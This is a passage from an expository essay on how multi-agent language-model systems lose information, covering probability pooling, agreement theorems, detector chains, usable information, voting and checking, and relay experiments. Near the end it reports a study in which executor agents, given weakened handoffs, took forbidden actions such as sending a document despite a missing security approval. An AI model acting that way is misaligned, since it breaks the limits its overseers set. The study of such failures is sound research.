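The reporting loss is zero if the private signals are independent given the truth and the shared evidence. Let $O_S$ be the odds of a fault given only the shared evidence. Agent $i$'s private signal multiplies these odds by a *likelihood ratio* $L_i$, which is the probability of that signal if there is a fault divided by its probability if there isn't. So agent $i$ reports odds of $O_i = O_S L_i$. Because the signals are independent given the truth, the correct joint odds are

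$$O_S \prod_i L_i = \frac{\prod_i O_i}{O_S^{\,n-1}}.$$

Taking logarithms, and writing $\operatorname{logit} p$ for the log of the odds $p/(1-p)$, gives the pooling formula for $n$ agents:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(Y{=}1 \mid S,U) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{logit} P_i - (n-1)\operatorname{logit} P(Y{=}1 \mid S).$$

Every agent's report includes the shared evidence, so the subtraction removes the extra copies. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* credits the rule to a 1982 paper by Robert Bordley.

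Suppose the three machine monitors again have private readings that are correct 70% of the time, and their shared inspection is correct 75% of the time. The inspection and two of the readings indicate a fault, and the third reading doesn't. The monitors report probabilities of 0.875, 0.875 and 0.5625, or odds of 7, 7 and 9/7. Multiplying the odds gives 63, a probability of 0.984, but this counts the inspection three times. The inspection contributes odds of 3, so dividing by $3^2$ removes the two extra counts. This leaves odds of 7, so the correct probability is 0.875. A simple average of the reports, 0.77, is too low.

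The condition of independence given the truth is easy to misjudge. In an example from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976), two people estimate the probability that a coin's next toss will come up heads. They start with a uniform prior over the coin's bias, and each has seen one earlier toss. A person who saw heads reports 2/3, and a person who saw tails reports 1/3. If they saw one of each, both should revise to 1/2, and the pooling formula agrees. But if both saw heads, the formula gives 0.8, while the correct answer is 0.75. The formula is wrong here because the tosses are independent given the coin's bias but not given the result of the next toss, which is what the two people are predicting.

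Aumann then supposes that neither person knows how many tosses the other has seen. Three heads and a tail also lead to a report of 2/3, as do 67 heads in 100 tosses. If the other person saw a single tail and reports 1/3, the pooled probability should be about 0.66 when the first person saw 100 tosses and 0.5 when the first person saw only one, but the two reports are the same in both cases. A probability alone omits how much evidence is behind it, so an agent that has read one document can report the same number as an agent that has read a thousand.

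### The connector problem

In some cases the probabilities contain no information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* describes a task in which two agents check whether a delivery matches an order. One agent knows which of two connector types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type the warehouse delivered. Each type is equally likely, and the order and the delivery are independent.

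Whichever connector type each agent sees, the probability of a match is 50%. Both agents report 50% every time, so their reports give no information about a match, even though the two types together determine the answer. The reporting loss is one bit, which is all of the initial uncertainty. Asking the agents to think harder or calibrate their estimates wouldn't help, because 50% is already the correct probability given what each one sees, so they have to exchange the connector types.

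The pooling formula fails here because its condition doesn't hold. The two types start out independent, but once we know that the delivery matches, either type determines the other. Auditors face a similar problem when they check a contract against an invoice, as do programmers when they check a function against the code that calls it. Neither item looks wrong by itself, because the error is a mismatch between the two.

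Total failure depends on the example's exact symmetry. Suppose instead that 51% of orders and 51% of deliveries are of type A. An agent that sees type A then reports 0.51, and an agent that sees type B reports 0.49. An ideal receiver could infer both types from these reports and know for certain whether they match. The pooling formula would still give something close to 50%, because it treats the reports as ordinary evidence and not as a code. Rounding the reports to the nearest ten percent would also erase the information. In principle, then, probabilities are often enough for an ideal decision maker, but it seems unwise to build a system that relies on agents decoding the second decimal place.

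### Agreement without shared evidence

Perhaps the agents could discuss their probabilities until they agree. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are *common knowledge*, the posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

The proof uses the smallest event that is common knowledge between the two people. This event divides into separate pieces, each a possible state of the first person's information. The first person's posterior is $q_1$ on every piece, so the probability over the whole event is also $q_1$. The same argument for the second person gives $q_2$ over the same event, so $q_1 = q_2$. Knowing each other's posteriors isn't enough to guarantee agreement. Aumann gives an example with four states in which the two people know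 each other's posteriors, 1/2 and 1/3, and still differ, because one of them can't be sure that the other knows both posteriors.

People can reach common knowledge by taking turns announcing their posteriors and updating on what they hear. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that this process always ends in agreement after finitely many steps if the number of possible states is finite, a result they restate in *Rational Dialogues* (2023). But for any number of rounds, there is a case in which one person keeps repeating one number and the other keeps repeating a different one for that long before they suddenly agree.

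*Rational Dialogues* also constructs a conversation in which the two speakers' successive announcements are 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. A debate that stopped as soon as the participants agreed would have ended at 1/4, but 3/4 is the correct figure given everything the two speakers know. Each repetition of 1/4 is informative because it rules out states in which the speaker would have been certain. After enough of these exclusions, one speaker can work out the correct figure.

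Even when the process runs to its end, the agents may agree on a number far from what their pooled evidence supports. In the connector problem, the two agents agree on 50% before exchanging any messages, and further announcements change nothing. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) calls this a false consensus and illustrates it with two private coin flips, where the question is whether the flips differ.

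Agreement also takes surprisingly little communication. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two ideal reasoners can come within $\epsilon$ of each other, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by exchanging on the order of $1/(\delta\epsilon^2)$ bits. They need only announce whether their estimate is well above, well below or close to that of an outsider who has heard the conversation so far. As Frongillo and colleagues point out, this number doesn't depend on how much the two reasoners know. Two agents with a library each would need no more bits to agree than two agents with a page each, so most of the libraries' contents may never enter the conversation.

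There is a condition under which agreement can be trusted. Let $X_i$ be agent $i$'s private signal and $h$ the conversation so far. If the signals are independent given the truth, Kong and Schoenebeck show that

$$I(Y;X_1,\dots,X_n \mid h) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(Y;X_i \mid h).$$

When the agents nearly agree, no agent's private signal would change the public estimate much, so each term on the right is small, say at most $\epsilon$. The information still missing from the conversation is then at most $n\epsilon$. When they agree exactly, nothing is missing, and *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) proves this case. In the connector problem, the inequality fails because the left side is one bit and the right side is zero.

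Frongillo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by assuming a form of diminishing returns. Two signals are *substitutes* if learning one is worth less to someone who already has the other, as is typical of two sensors on the same machine. The formal definition requires this to hold at every stage of the conversation. The connector types are *complements*. Learning what the customer ordered is worth nothing by itself, but it removes all the remaining error for someone who knows what the warehouse delivered.

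The discussion so far concerns agreement on probabilities, and agents that exchange only verdicts can do much worse. Suppose two agents each have one reading that is correct 80% of the time, and both readings indicate a fault. Each agent puts the probability of a fault at 0.8, below the 0.909 needed to justify a repair, so each recommends leaving the machine alone. They would recommend the same if their readings had indicated no fault, so their recommendations carry no information about the readings, however often they exchange them. Together, the two readings raise the probability to 0.941, and a repair then has an expected gain of 0.35. The agents could have reached this figure by exchanging their probabilities, because the readings are independent given the truth.

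### Summarising before the question is known

In the lookup problem, the agent with the evidence doesn't know which part of it matters, whereas the agents in the connector problem know what they need from each other. Suppose one agent has a manual with a yes/no entry for each of $K$ error codes, indicating whether the machine needs service. Another agent knows which code the machine is showing, and the answer is the single bit listed for that code.

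If the agent with the code asks first, it needs about $\log_2 K$ bits to name the code, and the reply takes one more. For a manual with 1,024 entries, that is 11 bits. If the agent with the manual has to write its message before it sees the question, it needs on the order of $K$ bits. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* takes this bound from Ilan Kremer, Noam Nisan and Dana Ron (1999).

To see why, suppose that a message allows the receiver to answer every possible question correctly. The receiver could then reconstruct the whole manual by answering all $K$ questions. There are $2^K$ possible manuals, so the message needs at least $K$ bits. The message must still be long even if some errors are allowed. If the entries are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, a message that lets the receiver answer correctly 90% of the time must contain at least 0.53 bits about each entry on average,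 or about 544 bits for a manual with 1,024 entries.

A short summary must therefore leave many questions unanswered, however well the agent writes it. If a manual has 64 such entries and the message is 16 bits long, the message can contain at most 16 bits about the manual, or an average of a quarter of a bit per entry. Since every code is equally likely to come up, the expected loss for the eventual question is at least 0.75 bits out of one. Copying out any 16 entries achieves this minimum.

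The same difficulty affects a pipeline in which a researcher agent summarises a folder before anyone has decided what the writer needs. The writer may discover while drafting that everything depends on one clause about late delivery. If the researcher can still answer questions, the writer can find out what the clause says in a short exchange. Otherwise the researcher would have had to anticipate the question or pass on most of the folder. A lead agent that writes specific instructions for its workers avoids the problem to the extent that it knows the right questions in advance.

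Asking first has no advantage if the question is already public, because the agent with the manual can send the one relevant entry without waiting. It also matters less if the table is small enough to send whole, as many tables and documents are. The bound counts bits and does not account for how well a model can find one entry among a thousand.

### Teams and chains of detectors

Economists and engineers studied groups with divided evidence long before language-model agents existed. Ao and colleagues trace their model to team decision theory, including a 1962 paper by Roy Radner on teams whose members share a goal but have different information. Each member's best decision rule depends on the others' rules, so a designer can't optimise the agents one at a time.

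This can make it worthwhile for an agent to do something that looks pointless. Suppose two agents each have one sensor reading, correct 80% of the time, and can't send messages. The second agent decides whether to repair the machine, and it can see whether the first has switched the machine to low power. Switching lowers the team's value by 0.05 and doesn't affect the fault. If the agents don't use the switch as a signal, the second should never repair, because one reading isn't enough to justify it, and the team's value is zero. If the first agent instead switches to low power whenever its reading indicates a fault, the second can repair when both readings do. On average, repairs then add 0.12 and switching subtracts 0.025, which leaves the team with 0.095.

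The first agent's action is worthwhile only because the second agent reads it as a message. Witsenhausen's counterexample involves the same kind of signalling, and decision rules that signal this way are hard to find.

The classical model most similar to a pipeline is a chain of detectors. Each detector takes its own reading, receives a short message from the previous detector, and sends a short message to the next. Does the chain's accuracy approach 100% as detectors are added? It would if all the readings were pooled, because many independent readings leave almost no doubt.

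Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis (2012), in *On Learning with Finite Memory*, study a chain in which each agent makes a yes/no decision and sees only the last few decisions. They assume that a reading's likelihood ratio stays within fixed limits, so no single reading can be arbitrarily convincing. Our sensors meet this assumption because their ratio is always 4 or 1/4. If each agent sees only one earlier decision, no set of rules makes the probability of a correct decision approach 1 as the chain grows, but some rules do if each agent sees two. Earlier work had found that a single message is also enough if it can take three or four values instead of two.

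In the sensor example, a one-bit chain can fail to become more accurate as agents are added. Suppose every agent tries to maximise its own chance of being right. An agent whose reading contradicts the previous verdict may find the two possibilities equally likely. If all agents follow their own reading in that case, the hundredth agent is right 80% of the time, just like the first. If they treat every tie as a fault instead, the fifth agent is right 85.6% of the time. Someone with all five readings would be right 94.2% of the time.

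The limits also depend on how convincing a reading can be. If its likelihood ratio has no upper limit, one-bit messages from a single predecessor are enough, because a sufficiently strong reading will occasionally correct a wrong verdict. Even then, *Robust Decentralized Detection and Social Learning in Tandem Networks* (2015) cites a result that the error in such chains falls more slowly than exponentially. Drakopoulos and colleagues contrast this with tree-shaped networks, where many agents report to each centre and the error can fall exponentially with the number of agents. For short messages and independent evidence, this favours a lead agent with many workers over a long pipeline.

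The rules that succeed with two predecessors are complicated, and agents don't arrive at them by pursuing their own accuracy. An agent that tries to give its own best answer tends to copy its predecessors once their verdicts outweigh its own reading, so that reading never reaches anyone else. Drakopoulos and colleagues also consider agents that care about the accuracy of all later agents, with less weight on those further away. Even then, the probability of a correct decision does not approach 1 in any equilibrium.

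A single agent can lose information in the same way. In Thomas Cover's original version of the one-predecessor model, a single agent takes one reading after another and can remember only its last decision. A single language-model agent that repeatedly replaces its context with a short summary is limited in much the same way as a pipeline with short handoffs.

In both cases, a better message may be short. If each agent passes on how many readings so far indicate a fault, and the next agent knows its own place in the chain, nothing is lost. For a thousand readings, the count fits in ten bits. The last agent has to produce a verdict, but the earlier agents do better to pass on a summary of the evidence that the next one can update.

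## Why limited computation changes the answer

Suppose one agent has to decide whether 8,051 is prime, and a second agent sends it the message "83 × 97". The number determines its factors, so the message is a garbling of the number and adds nothing for an ideal decision maker. But an agent that multiplies well and factors badly can check the product and be nearly certain that 8,051 is not prime, instead of guessing. Similarly, the axioms already imply a theorem, but few people could tell whether it is true without the proof.

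Limited computation is the main objection to applying the theorem to real systems. The theorem bounds the best possible use of evidence, and on most tasks of interest no model reaches that bound. Given the same outside signals, a single agent and a team differ only in how far they fall short of the bound, and the theorem doesn't determine which falls further short.

### Information that a limited reasoner can use

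Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to what a particular reasoner can compute. They start from a *predictive family* $\mathcal{V}$, the set of prediction rules that the reasoner can use. Each rule $f$ turns evidence $x$ into a probability distribution $f[x]$ over $Y$, and it has a default distribution $f[\varnothing]$ for when there is no evidence. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected log loss that any rule in the family can reach:

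$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big].$$

*Usable information* is the amount by which the evidence lowers this loss:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, it can behave very differently.

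Suppose one agent in the connector problem has both facts, the type the customer ordered and the type the warehouse delivered. Together, these facts provide one bit of information about whether the types match. But suppose the agent can only use rules that assign a score to each fact, add the scores, and convert the total into a probability. An order for type A should raise the probability of a match if the delivery was type A and lower it if the delivery was type B, and no fixed score can do both. The best rule of this form always reports 50%, so the usable information is zero. If a helper compares the two types and sends "same" or "different", a rule of the same form can predict the match perfectly, or as close to perfectly as we like. The helper's message raises the usable information from zero to one bit, even though the helper only processed evidence the agent already had.

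Xu and colleagues use encryption as their example. Under a public-key cipher such as RSA, an ideal reasoner could recover the plain text from the encrypted text and the public key, so the two texts have the same mutual information with whatever is being predicted. A reader with ordinary computing power can use almost nothing in the encrypted text. Decryption therefore increases usable information, so the data processing inequality doesn't hold for this measure.

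The inequality returns if the agent can do the helper's work itself. Let $t$ be the helper's processing, and suppose that for every rule $f$ in $\mathcal{V}$, the family also contains the rule "apply $t$, then $f$". Anything that the agent could predict from $t(X)$, it can then predict from $X$, so

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X) \to Y) \le I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y).$$

A helper is therefore useful only if it does work that the agent can't do within its own limits. A helper that is a copy of the same model has the same abilities, so its advantage has to come from extra tokens, different instructions or a different context. A single agent may be able to get all three.

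Usable information can be easier to estimate than mutual information, which is notoriously difficult to measure for complicated data. Xu and colleagues prove that if the predictive family isn't too complex, an estimate of usable information from $N$ examples typically has an error on the order of $1/\sqrt{N}$.

But the measure doesn't include how much computation the processing takes. Decrypting a message with the private key or by brute force would produce the same gain, though the first takes a moment and the second is infeasible. The measure also assumes the best rule in the family, which a real model may not have learned. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the constraint limits the time needed to run a rule but not the time needed to find it.

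Another assumption is that the agent can always ignore the evidence and use its default prediction. This guarantees that usable information is never negative on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that it can be negative in a single case, when the model would have predicted better without the input. A language model may not be able to ignore a bad paragraph in its context, so more text may make its predictions worse on average too.

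### Structure that a limited learner can extract

Finzi and colleagues ask how much a limited observer can learn from data. They consider programs that can generate data like $X$, and calculate how probable any particular $X$ is, within $T$ steps. The best program minimises its own length $|P|$ plus the number of bits needed to describe the data with its help:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log 1/P(X)]\big\}.$$

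The length of this program, $S_T(X) = |P^*|$, is the *epiplexity* of the data. It measures the structure the observer can extract. The other term, $H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log 1/P^*(X)]$, is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random. A sequence of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

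Computation can increase both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity, but the proof covers only the entropy. A pseudorandom generator stretches a random key of $k$ bits into a longer string of $n$ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. For an ideal observer, the string still has only $k$ bits of entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, time-bounded entropy rises by nearly $n-k$ bits. The added entropy is noise, and the string's epiplexity stays close to constant. The theorem therefore does not support the idea that processing evidence produces something useful for a decision.

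The case for new structure is mainly experimental. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Given a starting row of 64 cells, the models had to predict the row 48 steps later. They soon learned one rule, made no progress on a second, and kept improving on a third with more computation. Only the third had high epiplexity, although the three rules are about equally simple to write down. The researchers think a program's length probably sets no fixed limit on the epiplexity of its output, but they haven't proved it.

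A further test with the third rule compared two models. One had to predict the final row directly, so it learned more and more patterns that approximate the automaton's behaviour. The other could write out the rows in between. With little computation, the second model did worse than the first, but past a certain amount it suddenly did better, probably because it had learned to apply the simple rule one step at a time. It wrote all the steps itself, so the gain didn't require a second agent.

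Epiplexity does not measure whether the structure matters for a given decision, as Finzi and colleagues emphasise. A version exists for predicting $Y$ from $X$, but it measures the length of the best predictor, not how well anyone can decide with it. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) treats epiplexity and usable information as complementary. Usable information seems to fit handoffs better, because it concerns one target and one reader. Epiplexity is more helpful for choosing training data.

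### Drawing more samples

The easiest way to use more computation is to ask the same model again. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions and is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote of five answers is right if at least three of them are:

$$10(0.6^3)(0.4^2) + 5(0.6^4)(0.4) + 0.6^5 = 0.683.$$

With 25 answers, the vote is right with probability 0.846, and with 101 the probability is about 0.98. If the evidence settles each question, an ideal decision maker would be right every time without a vote, so voting only brings accuracy closer to that ideal.

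Independence is a strong assumption, though. It means that the model is no more likely to fail a question it has just got wrong than any other question. In reality, some questions are harder for a given model, and a misreading that occurs once will probably occur again. In each row of the following table, the model is still right 60% of the time overall, but the difficulty is distributed differently across questions.

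| Chance of a right answer on each attempt | Correlation between two attempts | Vote of five | Vote of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 0 | 0.683 | 1.00 |
| 70% on three quarters of questions, 30% on the rest | 0.125 | 0.668 | 0.75 |
| 90% on half of questions, 30% on the rest | 0.375 | 0.577 | 0.50 |
| 100% on six questions in ten, 0% on the rest | 1 | 0.600 | 0.60 |

In the second row, the gain from five votes shrinks only a little, but extra votes cannot raise accuracy above 75%. In the third row, voting is less accurate than a single answer. The model is right only 30% of the time on the hard half of the questions, and a vote of five reduces that to 16%. With very many votes, the system is right on exactly those questions where the model is right more often than not.

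The correlation alone doesn't determine how accurate the vote is. Suppose all five answers are copies of a single attempt 37.5% of the time and independent the rest of the time. The correlation is again 0.375, but the vote is now right 65.2% of the time. Predicting the effect of voting also requires knowing how often the model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one.

Real models do gain from repeated sampling. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025 for 14 pairs of models and benchmarks. On average, a single run was right 67.0% of the time and a majority vote of five runs was right 74.7%. If every question had been yes/no and each run had independently had a 67% chance of being right, the vote would have been right about 80% of the time. The comparison is rough, since difficulty varied across the pairs and many benchmark questions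 have more than two possible answers, but the gain was clearly smaller than this simple calculation predicts.

One agent can obtain this whole benefit by answering five times, if it clears its context between attempts. Otherwise it may repeat its earlier answers, and the attempts are no longer independent. Giving the five copies different job titles would help only if it made their errors less alike. Using different base models is more likely to help, although Kim and colleagues found that even different models often choose the same wrong answer.

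### Checking an answer

Voting doesn't take into account the reasons for an answer, so it fails whenever the wrong answer is the most popular. Checking proposed answers can work better when checking is easier than finding the answer, as with the factors of 8,051. Multiplying large primes is the standard candidate for a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Xu and colleagues point out that usable information for such functions depends on the direction of prediction, since the primes make their product easy to predict but the product helps little in predicting the primes.

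With a perfect checker, the system succeeds if any of the five answers is right. If the attempts are independent and each is right 60% of the time, the probability of success is $1 - 0.4^5 = 0.990$, compared with 0.683 for the vote. For the mixture of easy and hard questions in the table's third row, it is 0.916 with the checker and 0.577 with the vote. Shared errors still reduce the gain, but much less, because the system can succeed even when most of the attempts are wrong.

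Real checkers make mistakes. Suppose the checker approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the system keeps drawing independent answers, again right 60% of the time, until one passes. The final answer is then right with probability

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = 0.871.$$

If the checker shares the solver's misconceptions and approves 90% of the wrong answers too, the figure falls back to 0.6. A critic running on the same model as the solver may come close to this when both misunderstand the question in the same way.

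A single agent can multiply 83 by 97 as well as a second agent can. It may judge its own reasoning more leniently when that reasoning is in its context, but it can copy the answer into a fresh context and check it there. Many decisions also depend on questions that have no quick check, such as whether a supplier is reliable.

Checking also can't help if the decision is already the best that the evidence allows. As Ao and colleagues point out in the revised version of their paper, further calculation can only reduce the gap between the decision and that best one. They tested this on eight service assignments, which a planner agent had to complete from short reports about the available resources. The planner and a reviewer with the same reports were each right in five cases. A reviewer that could open the source records was right in all eight, after an average of 2.25 extra reads.

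The researchers also calculated the best possible decision from the reports. The planner and the first reviewer made that decision every time, even though the average probability of error was 0.454. The first reviewer therefore could not improve on the planner's decisions, and only more evidence could help. Eight cases are very few, but the calculation rules out poor reasoning as the cause of the errors, which accuracy figures alone could not have done.

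### Working in a short, clean context

A second agent may also help by reading less. Tran and Kiela represent context degradation by replacing the full context $C$ with an *effective context* $\tilde{C}$, in which relevant facts are missing, altered or buried among distractions. A team's messages $M$ come from $C$, not from $\tilde{C}$, so the data processing inequality doesn't guarantee that $I(Y;\tilde{C}) \ge I(Y;M)$. If the single agent's context is degraded enough, good messages can contain more information about the answer $Y$ than the agent extracts from the full context.

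The argument holds only if the agent writing the notes has some advantage over the agent reading them, such as a shorter portion of the folder, more time, or greater ability. If both are the same model and read the same long folder in the same way, the notes also come from a degraded context.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, tested several of these possibilities. On ContextBench, a coding benchmark, a small model had to choose the next item to work on and the type of action to take. With only its local view, it was right in 63.3% of steps. Adding the full context lowered its accuracy to 29.4%, so it did not ignore the text it couldn't use. A short message from a larger model raised its accuracy to 77.5%. A short message from a copy of itself gave 56.5%, which was better than the full context but worse than no message.

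Most of the improvement over the full context therefore didn't require a second agent. A single agent that didn't read the extra text would already have reached 63.3%, and exceeding that required a more capable sender. On ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, the larger model's messages lowered the small model's accuracy. The small model was right in 88.9% of steps without a message, 65.3% with one from the larger model and 91.7% with one from its copy. The test had only 72 steps, so the copy's advantage over no message is only two steps, but the drop with the larger model's messages is too big to dismiss.

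Xie and colleagues explain such reversals by separating what a message could contribute from how hard the message is to use. They prove that for some tasks and some limited readers, the raw context leads to no errors, while a shorter message with all the relevant information leads to errors almost half the time. For example, if one agent has two large primes and sends another only their product, an ideal receiver loses nothing, because the product determines both primes. But a receiver that can't factor the product can't recover the primes. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* avoids part of this problem by using a formula to combine the agents' probability reports. Its factual messages still go to a language model, so a failure there could be due to the message or to the reader.

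A single agent could clean up its own context. It could read the delivery records, write a note, clear its context, do the same with the audit reports, and then decide from the two notes. This takes about as many tokens as using two researcher agents. Such an agent is effectively a pipeline, as is Cover's agent that remembers only its last decision, so the dispute over one agent or several is partly about terminology.

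### Giving computation the credit

The theorem's defenders, including Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, accept that extra work on fixed evidence can improve a real model's decisions. They argue that these gains come from computation and should be labeled that way in comparisons. Tran and Kiela likewise attribute many reported advantages of teams to uncounted computation and to context effects.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi turns the reply into a calculation. Let $p_1$ be the accuracy of a single run, $p_{\text{team}}$ the accuracy of a team of $K$ agents, and $v(k)$ the accuracy of a vote of $k$ independent samples. If $k^*$ samples use as many tokens as the team does, then

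$$p_{\text{team}} - p_1 = \underbrace{[v(K) - p_1]}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{[v(k^*) - v(K)]}_{\text{extra tokens}} + \underbrace{[p_{\text{team}} - v(k^*)]}_{\text{coordination}}.$$

The number $k^*$ can be much larger than $K$, because agents that communicate also use tokens to read one another's answers. Suppose five agents debate for two rounds, each reading the other four answers before the second round, and each answer is as long as the prompt. The debate then uses as many tokens as 20 separate samples. Comparing it with a vote of five samples would therefore favor the team, and comparing it with a single run would favor the team far more.

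In the results from Choi and colleagues, debate was right 71.5% of the time, 4.5 percentage points above a single run and about three points below a vote on the five debaters' initial answers. The vote used less computation because it needed no discussion. On average, the apparent benefit of discussion therefore came from having five answers. Even a team that beats a vote with equal tokens might do worse than a single agent that uses those tokens on one long chain of reasoning or on checking.

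Tokens are also just one of the resources that agents use. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent samples and tool calls separately, because no single number can represent them all. Five agents that read different parts of a folder at the same time may finish well before one agent that reads the parts in turn, even if both use the same number of tokens. For a company that has to answer the supplier by noon, the faster team may be worth using even though it has no more evidence and reasons no better than the single agent.

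## Experiments that pass a question down a chain

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Ao and colleagues also tested their theory on language models. They used 200 four-option questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions, to compare a single agent with relays, in which each agent sends a message to the next and the last one picks an option. The models were gpt-4.1-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models from April 2025. The nine conditions differed in the number of agents, the form of the message or access to outside signals.

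| Condition | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | gpt-4.1-mini | 90.7% |
| One agent | o4-mini | 89.9% |
| Relay of two | gpt-4.1-mini | 41.2% |
| Relay of three | gpt-4.1-mini | 43.5% |
| Relay of three | o4-mini | 37.0% |
| Relay of five | gpt-4.1-mini | 22.5% |
| Relay of three that passes on probabilities (50 questions) | gpt-4.1-mini | 75.2% |
| One agent with Wikipedia | gpt-4.1-mini | 87.2% |
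| Wikipedia and a scholarly source | gpt-4.1-mini | 89.8% |
| Wikipedia twice | gpt-4.1-mini | 89.8% |
| Invented facts, no lookup tool | gpt-4.1-mini | 24.3% |
| Invented facts, with lookup tool | gpt-4.1-mini | 82.7% |

With gpt-4.1-mini, a single handoff cut accuracy by more than half. Adding a third agent changed accuracy little, and the five-agent relay scored slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. This drop is consistent with the theorem but doesn't follow from it, because a relay that passed the question along word for word would have lost no information.

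### A very narrow bottleneck

The instructions probably explain most of the collapse. The first agent read the question, but its prompt told it not to answer. The later agents never saw the question and had only the message from the agent before them. On a four-option question, the letter of the answer takes two bits, and the first agent would have picked the right letter about nine times in ten. Because the prompt kept it from sending that letter, the last agent had to choose an answer using only comments about the question.

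Few builders would design a pipeline this way. In the plan-and-execute workflow described earlier, for example, the second agent gets the original request along with the plan. The 47-point gap between one agent and the relay of three therefore measures the effect of a severe bottleneck, not the usual effect of a handoff.

The relay that passed probabilities scored 75.2%, but the researchers ran it on only 50 of the questions. The three-agent prose relay scored 58.1% on those 50, so the gain is about 17 points, rather than the 32 suggested by comparing it with the prose relay's score on the full set. A list of probabilities also reveals which option the first agent thinks is right, and the later agents mostly forwarded that answer, so the gain may have little to do with numbers being better than words. A fairer comparison would have let the first agent in the prose relay state its answer.

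The small number of questions also makes the results less certain. The published margin of error for the single agent, 0.7 points, would be correct for 5,973 independent runs, but these runs repeated the same 200 questions about 30 times each. A different 200 questions could easily change the accuracy by a few points, and a different 50 could change it by more. This could explain some of the smaller differences, but the accuracy of the prose relays fell by far too much for it to be the cause.

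One of those smaller differences is that the agent with access to Wikipedia scored 3.5 points below the agent without it, although an extra source can't make an ideal decision maker do worse. A figure caption in the paper reports a gain of 3.8 points instead, but that would require a baseline accuracy of about 83.4%, which none of the reported conditions has, so the caption's figure is best ignored. Adding a scholarly source did no better than using Wikipedia twice. The model could already answer most of these questions from its training, which left little for any source to add.

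The invented facts give a much cleaner test of an outside signal because no model could have learned them in training. The lookup tool raised gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy from chance to 82.7%, a gain due entirely to new evidence.

Ao and colleagues also examined whether relays lose more accuracy when they distort the probabilities more. They found correlations of 0.72 and 0.44, which correspond to about half and a fifth of the variation in lost accuracy. But their formula for the loss from a message uses an ideal reasoner's posteriors, while the experiment used the models' own output probabilities, which can be badly calibrated. Those probabilities also shift both when a message omits something and when the reader misunderstands the message, two effects that the formula separates. Some correlation was likely in any case, because an agent that puts less probability on the right option will choose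 it less often.

### Which details disappear first

Chains with a more natural instruction also lose a lot of information. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) started with an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. They asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to share the important parts with the next agent, which saw only that message and received the same instruction. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps each and tracked 26 details.

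On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived. The name of the city survived in every chain, and sums of money and quantities also tended to survive. Dates survived 35% of the time and the council's 6–3 vote 30% of the time. Percentages, quotations and durations mostly disappeared within a few steps. Hedges and claims, such as a councilman's objection that the timeline was unrealistic, had a half-life of one step. The text shrank to about 50 words, and the agents generally deleted details without inventing replacements. Asking for a final version for a human reader restored almost none of the lost details.

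In the supplier example, the writer might still know the supplier's name and the value of the contract, but not what share of deliveries came late or who doubted the figures. A decision to sign is likely to depend on the missing details.

A second test used ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very hedged to extremely assertive. Their assertiveness initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, but after 100 steps all ten were close to 4.4. The cautious versions had become more confident and the overconfident ones more cautious, so the lost hedges don't show that models always exaggerate. Either change harms a reader who has to tell strong evidence from weak, as in the repair decision.

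Ghafouri and Ferrara also showed people the final texts from their chains. Readers found these texts more credible and polished than the originals but recalled fewer facts from them. A supervisor who reads only the last message may therefore see little sign of what was lost.

These chains weren't informing any decision, though, so each agent had to guess what was "important". An agent that knew the reader was deciding whether to fund the libraries might well have kept the percentages.

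A finding can also be passed on and still not affect the decision. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, used invented office tasks in which an action was forbidden until some condition, such as an approval, had been met. In all 1,296 cases they analysed, a reviewer agent had correctly identified the problem. Another model call turned the review into a handoff, and an executor agent chose an action based on the handoff, without seeing the full policy. In one example, the handoff still mentioned a missing security approval but called it a formality. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

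When the researchers passed the requirement on directly, no executor took a forbidden action. When messages were compressed over several handoffs, 97.2% of them weakened or lost the requirement, and executors took a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. Messages that left the problem for someone else to resolve weakened the requirement less often (76.7%) but led to forbidden actions more often (60.8%). The share of damaged messages is therefore a poor predictor of bad decisions.

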